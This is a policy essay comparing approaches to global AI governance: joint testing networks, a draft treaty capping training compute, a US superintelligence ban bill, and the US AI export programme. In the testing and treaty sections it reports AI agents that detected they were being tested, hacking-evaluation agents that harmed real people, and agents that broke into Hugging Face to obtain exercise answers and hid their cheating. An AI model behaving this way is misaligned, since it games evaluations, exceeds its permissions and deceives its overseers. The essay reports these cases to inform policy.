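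In Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States joined China and many others in a voluntary declaration, mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Companies there also promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, which the network's exercises had shown was needed.

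Funding can end sooner than a declaration. At the network's launch, the United States designated $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for work on safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on the risks of AI-generated content. The next administration closed the agency in 2025.

### Who runs the tests

The network has only ten members. China is not one of them, and Kenya is the only African member. Members also have unequal roles. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading the three exercises also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the July exercise, including some on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Its staff marked the answers in Kiswahili, one of the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable.

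Canada has no record of running a model in these exercises either, so poverty is not the whole explanation. The published documents do not show whether the two countries wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. That would improve accuracy as well as fairness, since Kenyan testers who controlled the scoring could correct a judge that misreads Kiswahili.

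China's absence matters more for diplomacy, because an agreement on measurement that leaves out Chinese laboratories misses many of the most capable models. A Chinese institute could still repeat the 2024 mathematics test on the same model and compare scores with CAISI without joining the network, since the network publishes its methods and much of its software is open. The test uses school arithmetic, so it would reveal no secrets, and the two sides would learn whether their testing methods produce consistent results before they tried anything sensitive.

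### What happens after a bad result

No government has to act on a finding by the network. The same problem arises within countries. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that one of the most consequential choices for the new German institute is what happens when researchers uncover a serious risk. Some governments want binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models in September 2026.

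Supporters of joint testing can reply that the United States stays in the network because it is not binding, and that a legislature can adopt a tested method later. This is a fair defence of the network, but it doesn't justify waiting. A government that already trusts its institute can decide now which results would delay a release, and refine the test as the science improves.

### Models that notice the test

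Some of the agents in the July 2025 exercise detected that they were in a simulation. In the English tasks alone, markers noted at least two such cases with one model and five with the other. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, complied and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused outside a test, in which case the result makes it look more dangerous than it is. A model that behaves well only under observation would look safer than it is, so testers cannot correct for the problem by adjusting every score in the same direction.

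The problem has grown since then. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. Joint testing can add to the difficulty, because later models can more easily learn tasks that partners publish. Canada's institute recommends being open about aims and methods but withholding sensitive datasets. Partners could similarly exchange tasks privately, although outsiders would then find the results harder to check.

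More realistic tests would also give models fewer clues that they are being tested, but they can be dangerous. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, and by October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work. A joint exercise could put such agents in several countries at once, so the partners would need to agree on how to contain them as well as how to score them.

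## The case for binding international limits

Incident channels and joint tests do not stop anyone from building a dangerous model. Some researchers and legislators therefore want states to agree on which AI systems and uses to prohibit for everyone, and to enforce the agreement.

### Why warnings and tests may come too late

Warning another government helps when people can still repair the damage. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents took part in July's break-in at Hugging Face, looking for answers to an exercise. They also tried to hide their cheating, while telling one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. People regained control of those agents. A much more capable system that behaved this way might prevent anyone from switching it off, and warning another government would then achieve nothing.

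Tests can also come too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the model exists and someone can steal it. The paper therefore proposes limiting training itself. It favors doing so by treaty because it estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

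How much weight a government should give this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues use a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures are guesses, since no superintelligence has ever existed to provide data. But a government could put the risk well below 10 per cent and still have reason to worry, because nuclear power regulators already act on risks hundreds of times smaller. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion, or expects superintelligence in a century, has little reason to support a halt now.

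### Red lines, licences and a halt

A *red line* forbids a particular use or behaviour of AI without restricting the rest. Biden and Xi set a red line on use in 2024, when they promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A red line on behaviour might forbid the release of any model that copies itself to other computers without permission. A government can keep the nuclear promise by giving orders to its own officers. To enforce the rule on copying, it needs a test that shows what a model would do outside the laboratory, which is difficult because some models can already detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

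Under a *licensing threshold*, a developer needs a regulator's permission to train a model above a certain size. Size usually means the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer then has extra duties and does not need a licence. Licensing is flexible because a regulator can refuse one training run and approve the next, but it relies on the regulator being able to tell a safe run from a dangerous one.

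Supporters of a *halt* doubt that anyone can. They would forbid all work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it reliably pursue what people want. The American bill of September 2026 combines all three proposals.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Their draft has 15 articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states and would be the first two members of its Executive Council. A technical body under them would run the daily work.

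The limits on training depend on how much computation a run uses and whether it creates a new model or modifies an existing one.

| Computation in one training run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Permission and monitoring | Permission and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Permission and monitoring | Banned |
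| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

A developer that needed permission would have to show the technical body all its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing at the site before training began. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

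The draft would set a low upper limit on training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, which people could keep using but could not modify heavily. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave a margin for better algorithms. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap existing ships.

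Any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them if necessary. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, but inspectors would check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Factories would have to let the coalition track every new AI chip from production to installation, or stop making AI chips.

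The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model easily but would need years to train a forbidden one.

That calculation holds only while algorithms stand still. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. After four years,

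computation needed = 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

and the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. The draft therefore restricts research as well. It covers better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. A ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing the work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain free.

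This is the hardest part of the draft to reconcile with the norms of an open society. Scher and colleagues call it regrettable but necessary, and cite American nuclear secrecy law, which treats information about weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. Nuclear weapons design was also a small, mostly governmental field, whereas tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences.

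### States outside the agreement

Countries that refused to join would normally get no AI chips or chip-making equipment from members. They could still rent computing power inside member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have great difficulty signing a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that it accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

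If a state outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They would have to keep such action proportionate, say publicly what would end it, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

A definition in Article II broadens this power by presuming that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. A country outside the coalition that trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, perhaps to serve its own language, would fall under that presumption even though it had never agreed to the limits. If members bombed that country, their promise not to retaliate would not bind it, and it might have nuclear weapons.

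Leaving would also be difficult. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable all its large AI clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

### How governments might get there

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, and they sketch a path in six stages as one possibility.

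1. The United States and China declare that neither will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on ways to check an agreement.
2. They open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential accounts of their most consequential AI systems each year, and announce large training runs beforehand.
3. They negotiate the limits and try out the checks on each other.
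4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. People build superintelligence, once they know how to do it safely.

The incident channel of September 2026 belongs to stage two, although it still has no published terms. The two governments have not made the stage-one pledge on cyberattacks. The early stages are worth having even for a government that would never accept stage four. Supporters of modest talks and supporters of a halt can therefore work together for some time before they have to disagree.

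### Who wants limits

Support for limits is broad but declines as the proposals become more demanding. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations in September 2025, had more than 200 prominent signatories. It asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, without specifying exactly which ones. With less than a month left before that deadline, the United States still opposes global rules.

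The *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. Its tens of thousands of signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. They did not endorse any particular treaty, so their number does not measure support for inspections or air strikes.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders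 and Casar, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. The bill would also commit the United States to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the bill's backers, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Others who worry about AI did not back it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group whose head wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes a permanent ban by one country alone, though he wants an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus, 2026).

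The bill has not become law. Its prospects were poor from the start in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may be. Parties must ensure that the development and use of AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people a way to seek redress when an AI system violates their rights. They must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban, but may decide that none do. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

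Governments can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take other suitable measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose to apply them directly and Ukraine chose other measures, while the European Union relies on its AI Act.

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, and would take effect at least three months after that. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, and only the European Union had ratified it. Even if four more ratifications followed immediately, the treaty could not take effect before February 2027. More than two years after it opened for signature, a treaty far less demanding than a halt still lacks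 the ratifications it needs, which suggests that a halt would take either much longer or an event that seriously alarmed governments.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A halt would cost least where today's models are good enough. Consider the clinics' AI assistant from the beginning, and suppose it runs on an existing open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its weights. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each *token*, a word or piece of a word. The clinics could therefore train it further on

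10²² ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 24 billion tokens

without asking anyone, which is far more text than their records would contain. They would lose the better general-purpose models of later years, and with them any diagnosis that only those models could have made. Scher and colleagues accept this loss and would allow specialised medical AI to continue. Whether the exchange is a good one depends again on the chance of catastrophe. A halt that lasted decades would cost patients a great deal if the danger turned out to be small.

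The objection that the treaty would concentrate power is harder to answer. Either founding member of the Executive Council could veto the technical body's decisions, and together the two could amend the treaty for everyone else. Both would have to agree to a surprise inspection of a suspected site, so each could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for blocked inspections, but this does little for a country without satellites.

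They concede that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This argument is hard to reconcile with their fear that nobody can align one. If they are right about that, nobody will rule the world with a superintelligence, and the choice is between concentrating power in governments and extinction. For a government that thinks extinction unlikely, the surveillance remains a serious drawback.

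### Defining the ban

The sponsors of the American bill define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Some present models arguably fit. The bill would also ban "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, which the agents at Hugging Face had already shown. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they would ban. A sponsor who thinks today's models are too dangerous may intend this. But Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and developers who could face prison need to know which systems it covers.

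Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no one can safely test for that ability. Their limits on computation avoid the need to test, since an engineer can work out before a training run begins whether it will exceed 10²⁴ operations. However, the limit also restricts harmless large models, and it misses dangerous small ones and models that become more capable by computing for longer when they answer, without further training.

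The draft is already out of date on one point. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Laboratories now use AI agents for a growing share of their own research. An agreement signed today would also have to control what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive than controlling training.

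## The case for exporting AI from trusted suppliers

A treaty that limited new models would still leave governments free to buy existing ones. Supporters of AI exports argue that a health ministry wanting an AI assistant will get one from somebody, and that the supplier may be able to read patients' records, change the software or end the service. They conclude that the safest course is for a trustworthy supplier to make a good offer first. In American policy, the suppliers considered trustworthy are mainly American companies, and those considered untrustworthy are mainly Chinese.

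### Why the supplier matters

The case rests partly on law. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese law compels the country's firms to cooperate on state security even when they work abroad. If a Chinese company hosts the clinics' assistant and an intelligence officer in Beijing asks for a foreign general's medical records, the company may have no lawful way to refuse, even if its staff are honest and its software is excellent. American agencies can also compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad. Supporters trust American courts to limit such demands, but a government that is not an American ally may be less reassured.

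The first supplier also tends to stay. After five years, the clinics' records are in its format and the nurses know its screens, so changing supplier would be expensive. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* adds that the governance assumptions in the original design usually outlast the contract. For example, if the first system let the interior ministry search patients' records, the government might ask a later supplier to keep that feature.

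Supporters therefore think the time to act is limited. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, warns of Chinese competitors that offer "AI in a box", a ready-made bundle that a buyer with few engineers can use. NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* says that letting China dominate the world's AI infrastructure would be "a strategic error of historic proportions". The first Trump administration used similar reasoning about telephone networks in its Clean Network initiative, which promoted trusted vendors over Chinese ones.

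Exporting AI also has a commercial motive. American companies hold about half of the world semiconductor market and make roughly three-quarters of their sales abroad, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. Export revenue therefore funds much of the industry whose lead the policy is meant to protect.

How much control the supplier keeps depends on what it sells. *America's AI Exports Program*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that advised the Commerce Department on the policy, prefers American-operated cloud services to chip sales in countries that are not close allies. A cloud company can check who its customers are, keep basic records of their use and cut off anyone who misuses the service, whereas a company that has shipped its chips can do little. However, the cloud company could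 also cut off a legitimate customer, such as a health ministry. IFP recognizes that most countries want American technology without depending on America, and suggests data centres inside the buyer's country and *confidential computing*, hardware that protects data even while a program is using it. These measures would help keep the clinics' records private but would not guarantee that the service continued after a dispute with Washington.

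### From the Action Plan to a call for proposals

The Trump administration made exports a central part of its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan's international chapter called for "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. It also called for tighter enforcement of the controls that keep advanced chips from rivals, and directed the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

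On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to set up an export programme. The International Trade Administration (2025), the department's export office, said Commerce would invite proposals from industry-led groups of companies. Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025, with a website to connect American companies with "trusted foreign buyers", according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The invitation for proposals was due by the same date but came more than five months late, on 1 April 2026.

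The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. A *pre-set* consortium is a standing team of companies that offers a package to one or more markets without having to name a buyer. The package must cover five layers, which the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* explains in plainer terms. The table applies these layers to the clinics.

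| Layer | What it includes | In a package for the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networks, cloud services | Computing power in a regional data centre |
| Data pipelines and labelling | Tools that collect, clean and prepare data | Software that turns paper records into usable entries |
| Models and systems | Large general models or specialised ones | The model that suggests diagnoses |
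| Security | Protection for models, data and infrastructure | Encryption, log-ins and a watch for intruders |
| Applications | Products for a sector, such as health, farming or defence | The program in which the nurse types symptoms |

A buyer does not have to take every layer, so a ministry with its own data centre could do without the first. Commerce also promised to interpret the layers broadly, and it set no minimum number of members. Both decisions allow the smaller offers that IFP had recommended. IFP cited as a warning a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, backed by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The project had reportedly stalled because it was too large for local demand.

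### Who may join, and how American a package must be

One American company, the *anchor member*, submits the proposal and is responsible for it. This company must have experience abroad and no foreign parent company. The largest supplier by value in each layer must also be a member. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or be majority-controlled by such a country or its nationals. Applicants must disclose any hardware from such firms, which suggests Commerce may tolerate some.

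The owner of an AI model must be at least 51 per cent American-owned and American-controlled. Commerce makes an exception for an open-weight model if a qualifying American company adapts, secures and supports it. An American firm could therefore build the clinics' assistant on an open-weight model from Mistral, a French laboratory, but it could not use Moonshot's Kimi, even if Kimi diagnosed the local diseases well.

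The US-content rule applies only to hardware. Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Suppose the clinics need $7 million of servers with 40 per cent American content and $3 million of cooling and power equipment with 80 per cent. Then

US content = (0.4 × 7 + 0.8 × 3) ÷ 10 = 52 per cent

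and the package passes. If the ministry insists on buying the cooling and power equipment from local factories, the share falls to 28 per cent. Commerce could then ask for changes, or approve the package anyway as an exception in the national interest. The percentage helps American factories, but it gives the ministry no information about how secure the servers are.

In exceptional cases, the Commerce Department can let a foreign company act as a "National Champion Enterprise" and supply most of the hardware, or the AI model, in a package for its own country. A Japanese company could have this role in a package for Japan but not in one for Indonesia.

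### The national-interest judgment and its rewards

The Secretary of Commerce decides whether a package serves the national interest, after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Officials consider whether the package follows the rules and advances the aims of Trump's order, along with national security and cybersecurity. They have no fixed scoring formula, so they can weigh these factors differently for each proposal, and they may approve any number of packages. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, a critical essay published by Consensus Drift in April 2026, objects that Commerce never defined "national interest". A flexible standard lets officials support a strategically valuable package that a formula would reject, but it also makes favouritism harder to detect.

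Approved packages go on a list that American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign buyers. Officials may also introduce the consortium to foreign governments, advocate for particular deals, review its export licence applications faster, and refer it to public lenders ahead of others. Commerce guarantees none of this. The government can still refuse a licence, and each lender applies its own standards.

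### What Commerce asks about security and safety

Commerce requires applicants to describe the privacy and security measures in the package and name the American cybersecurity standards those measures meet, or comparable ones that suit the market. Officials then check the package against standards such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which covers how an organisation protects its systems, detects intruders and recovers from attacks. They may also use a NIST publication that lists minimum security controls according to how much harm a breach would do. Applicants must also identify any destinations, users or uses that could raise export-control problems.

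The rules do not require a safety test. An applicant need not report how often its model gives wrong answers, how well the model works in the buyer's languages, or whether its agents stay within the systems they have permission to use. It also need not send the model to CAISI, report accidents after the sale, or follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks. An official could raise these matters under "other risk-mitigation considerations", a phrase in the list of national security factors, but the applicant would have had no duty to collect the evidence.

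A consortium could therefore meet every security requirement with an assistant that encrypted the children's records perfectly but recommended the wrong dose. Supporters can fairly answer that this is an export programme and that the buyer's own regulators should decide which medical software is safe. That works where the regulator has people who can test AI. In other countries, the only assurance a minister receives may be an American official calling the package "vetted", and the minister may reasonably assume that someone has checked the diagnoses.

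### Seventy-eight applications, 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce approved the first 33 consortia on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Approvals so far cover 42 per cent of the applications. Commerce also tightened its chip controls on China the same day, advancing both halves of the Action Plan's export policy.

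By then the administration had put its term "super intelligence" (SI) into the programme's name, and the Commerce Department's gateway for these exports had become the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The products are more ordinary than the name suggests; Salesforce, an American business software company, offers AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models, and its Informatica software manages the data.

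A deal-specific route, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single sale and supply only the layers it requires. A firm that wanted to sell the clinics an application for their existing servers would not have to assemble a full-stack package.

### Allies, lenders and a bill in the Senate

The Exports Program deals with finished systems, while Pax Silica, a partnership the State Department launched in December 2025, deals with secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first signatories, and India joined in February 2026. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported in August that the State Department had started a programme under the Pax Silica name to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies.

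The two policies define a trusted source differently. A Japanese component is part of the secure supply chain under Pax Silica, but the Exports Program's hardware rule counts it as foreign, which lowers the American share. So an exporter could follow the State Department's advice on suppliers and then need an exception from Commerce.

Public money is plentiful for a single project but small compared with the industry's own spending. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, and the White House wants to direct it to full-stack packages, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. Including the government's International Development Finance Corporation, IFP counts about $305 billion over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year. That is 8 per cent of the $650 billion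 that the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026. The money also has to cover roads, power stations and other projects. IFP notes that the Export-Import Bank's leaders have signalled that all of the remaining $100 billion could go to energy and critical minerals, which would leave little for AI.

Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, have proposed a separate $500 million fund at the State Department. That is about 1 per cent of the two lenders' average annual capacity. The fund could make a difference to training, feasibility studies or small projects, but it could not pay for many large data centres. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, the proposal will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

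### Would the deals happen anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, write that the programme's "strategic logic is sound", but they fear that the government will take credit for deals that companies would have closed without its help. The Commerce Department named no target countries and left its criteria vague, so companies can apply for the markets they already prefer. If officials help an American cloud company sell to a rich ally that was about to sign anyway, they have used time and perhaps public financing without changing the ally's choice of supplier.

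The state of the market makes this a serious worry. IFP reports that by 2025 American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, sees little sign that these companies have trouble reaching customers and warns that they may free-ride on the government's efforts. Salesforce says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Its place on the list is no evidence that it needs help, though it may still use the programme to enter countries where it could not compete before.

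Official figures can overstate a programme's effect by counting exports that would have happened anyway. IFP cites audited data from the US Trade and Development Agency, according to which each dollar the agency spent in fiscal year 2024 generated $231 in American exports. If nine-tenths of those exports would have happened without the agency, its contribution was about $23 per dollar. That would still be impressive, but a government needs to know which figure is right before it expands a programme.

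Supporters' best answer is to focus on markets that are harder to enter. *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, recommends using the programme to open strategically important markets that companies struggle to enter. CNAS would concentrate public money on "swing markets", where companies may invest less than American strategy requires. IFP suggests Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and would avoid subsidies in the European Union, where American companies are already strong.

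Commerce adopted part of this advice. Under the April rules, a package has a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer choosing between an American product and one from a country of concern. But this is only a preference, and Commerce can approve a package for any foreign market. The deal-specific route could be stricter, because officials can ask what will happen to a particular sale if they do nothing. It could also make the problem worse, because a company with a named buyer may already be close to completing the deal.

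Commerce could test the criticism by tracking both the 33 applicants it approved and those it did not. If both groups enter the same markets at the same speed, the programme is probably adding little. Officials presumably chose the stronger proposals, which would bias the comparison in the programme's favour, so that bias would not easily explain a finding of no difference.

### Trusted or tested?

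The Department of Commerce's (2026) call for proposals promoted "trusted American systems" as a foundation for infrastructure around the world. Under the programme's rules, that trust depends mostly on who owns a company and where it is based. Critics object that nationality is a poor guide to whether a system works safely. July's break-ins involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. An American model trained on too few local cases will give the clinics bad advice, just as a Chinese one would.

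FDD's legal argument is a partial reply. A test shows how a system behaves when it is tested, but the company that hosts the system can later replace the model. It can also copy every patient's record without changing any diagnosis, and a score on a medical exam would not reveal either action. Even if the system does perfectly on the test, the ministry therefore has good reason to care who controls it and which government can give the hosting company orders.

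This reply justifies checking ownership as well as testing the model. Testing is still needed because a trustworthy owner can supply a model that fails by accident. The Commerce Department now requires the ownership check but leaves testing to others, although CAISI is part of the department.

Before the call for proposals opened, IFP, whose authors include Winter-Levy, proposed that the government work with CAISI to favour export packages that include a "sovereign evaluations toolkit", hardware and software that a buyer can use to test American models itself and compare them with rivals. Supporters of exports have a commercial reason to like the idea, since a health ministry has a better reason to buy an American model that did best on its own patients' cases than one that a diplomat recommended. The April rules do not require such a toolkit, but a consortium could include one. The ministry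 would still need doctors to choose the cases and engineers to run the tests.

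## The case for access and capacity building first

Many health ministries have no doctors or engineers to spare for testing AI models. Governments across Africa, Asia and Latin America want to address such shortages first. They think the larger danger for most of the world is being excluded from AI's benefits and from decisions about its risks. They also expect safety rules written without them to serve them badly. UN officials and the Chinese government hold similar views.

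### Why exclusion may be the larger danger

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). All other countries share the remaining tenth. A country without such machines can rent computing power or download a model, but people elsewhere have already decided which languages and diseases the model should cover well. Wang and Jiang, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, add that the same few countries and companies also dominate standard-setting.

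A government can reasonably put capacity first even if it takes catastrophic risks seriously. Zambia, for example, has no frontier AI laboratory to regulate, so its laws can hardly change the chance that someone builds a dangerous superintelligence. But hiring ten competent people at its health regulator could change what happens in its clinics within a year.

Rules for frontier models can also miss the harms that people in poorer countries are most likely to suffer. Suppose a developer trained the clinics' 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token,

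training computation = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer would avoid the extra duties for systemic risk even if the model confused two drugs whenever a nurse wrote in Kiswahili. European rules on medical software might catch the error, but only for patients in Europe. A Kenyan negotiator would have good reason to ask for tests in more languages.

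Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the United Nations, said many governments were "eager to finally have a say", according to the transcript of the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Ticon Africa, a technology group, wants African countries to help write international rules rather than rely solely on standards from other continents, ITEdgeNews reports. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist behind the call for red lines, doubts that the market will close the gap. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), she warns that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits."

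In its version of this case, China puts more of the blame on other governments. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that monopolies and controls would make AI "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. He also called the chip shortage a bottleneck. That complaint applies more to China, the main target of American chip controls, than to a rural clinic, which may run short of money and electricity long before it needs an advanced chip.

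Access and capacity can also conflict. A ministry can start using a foreign AI assistant within weeks but needs years to train people who can judge it. A government that puts access first may therefore expose patients to a system that nobody in the country can check.

### What capacity for safety consists of

Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that countries in the Global South generally lack capacity for technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting, Xinhua reported. For the clinics, that would mean lacking test cases, people who can use them, a system for reporting harm, and a regulator with the power to refuse approval.

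The test cases have to come from local patients. Suppose doctors check the assistant's advice on 300 such cases and find no dangerous doses. If the true rate were one in 100,

chance of finding none = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

so the ministry can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But in clinics that treat 200,000 children a year, a rate just below one in 100 would still mean almost 2,000 dangerous doses. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 cases. The ministry should also keep the cases secret from suppliers, who could otherwise train their models on them.

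Trained evaluators turn those cases into a result that others can trust. Doctors must recognise plausible but wrong advice, and engineers must know how a change in instructions can affect a score. People are still needed for marking, because the automated judges in the international tests were least reliable in languages such as Kiswahili. A short course won't be enough without a job at the end, because a bank or a foreign laboratory can offer a newly trained engineer several times a civil servant's salary.

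Once the assistant is in use, the ministry needs *incident reporting*, a routine way for staff to report harm and near misses. A nurse who notices one wrong dose may blame her own typing. If 40 clinics report the same mistake to one office, the office can see that the assistant is at fault and warn the other clinics. The office could also receive warnings from abroad. Without one, a country would gain little from an international incident channel even if other governments invited it to join.

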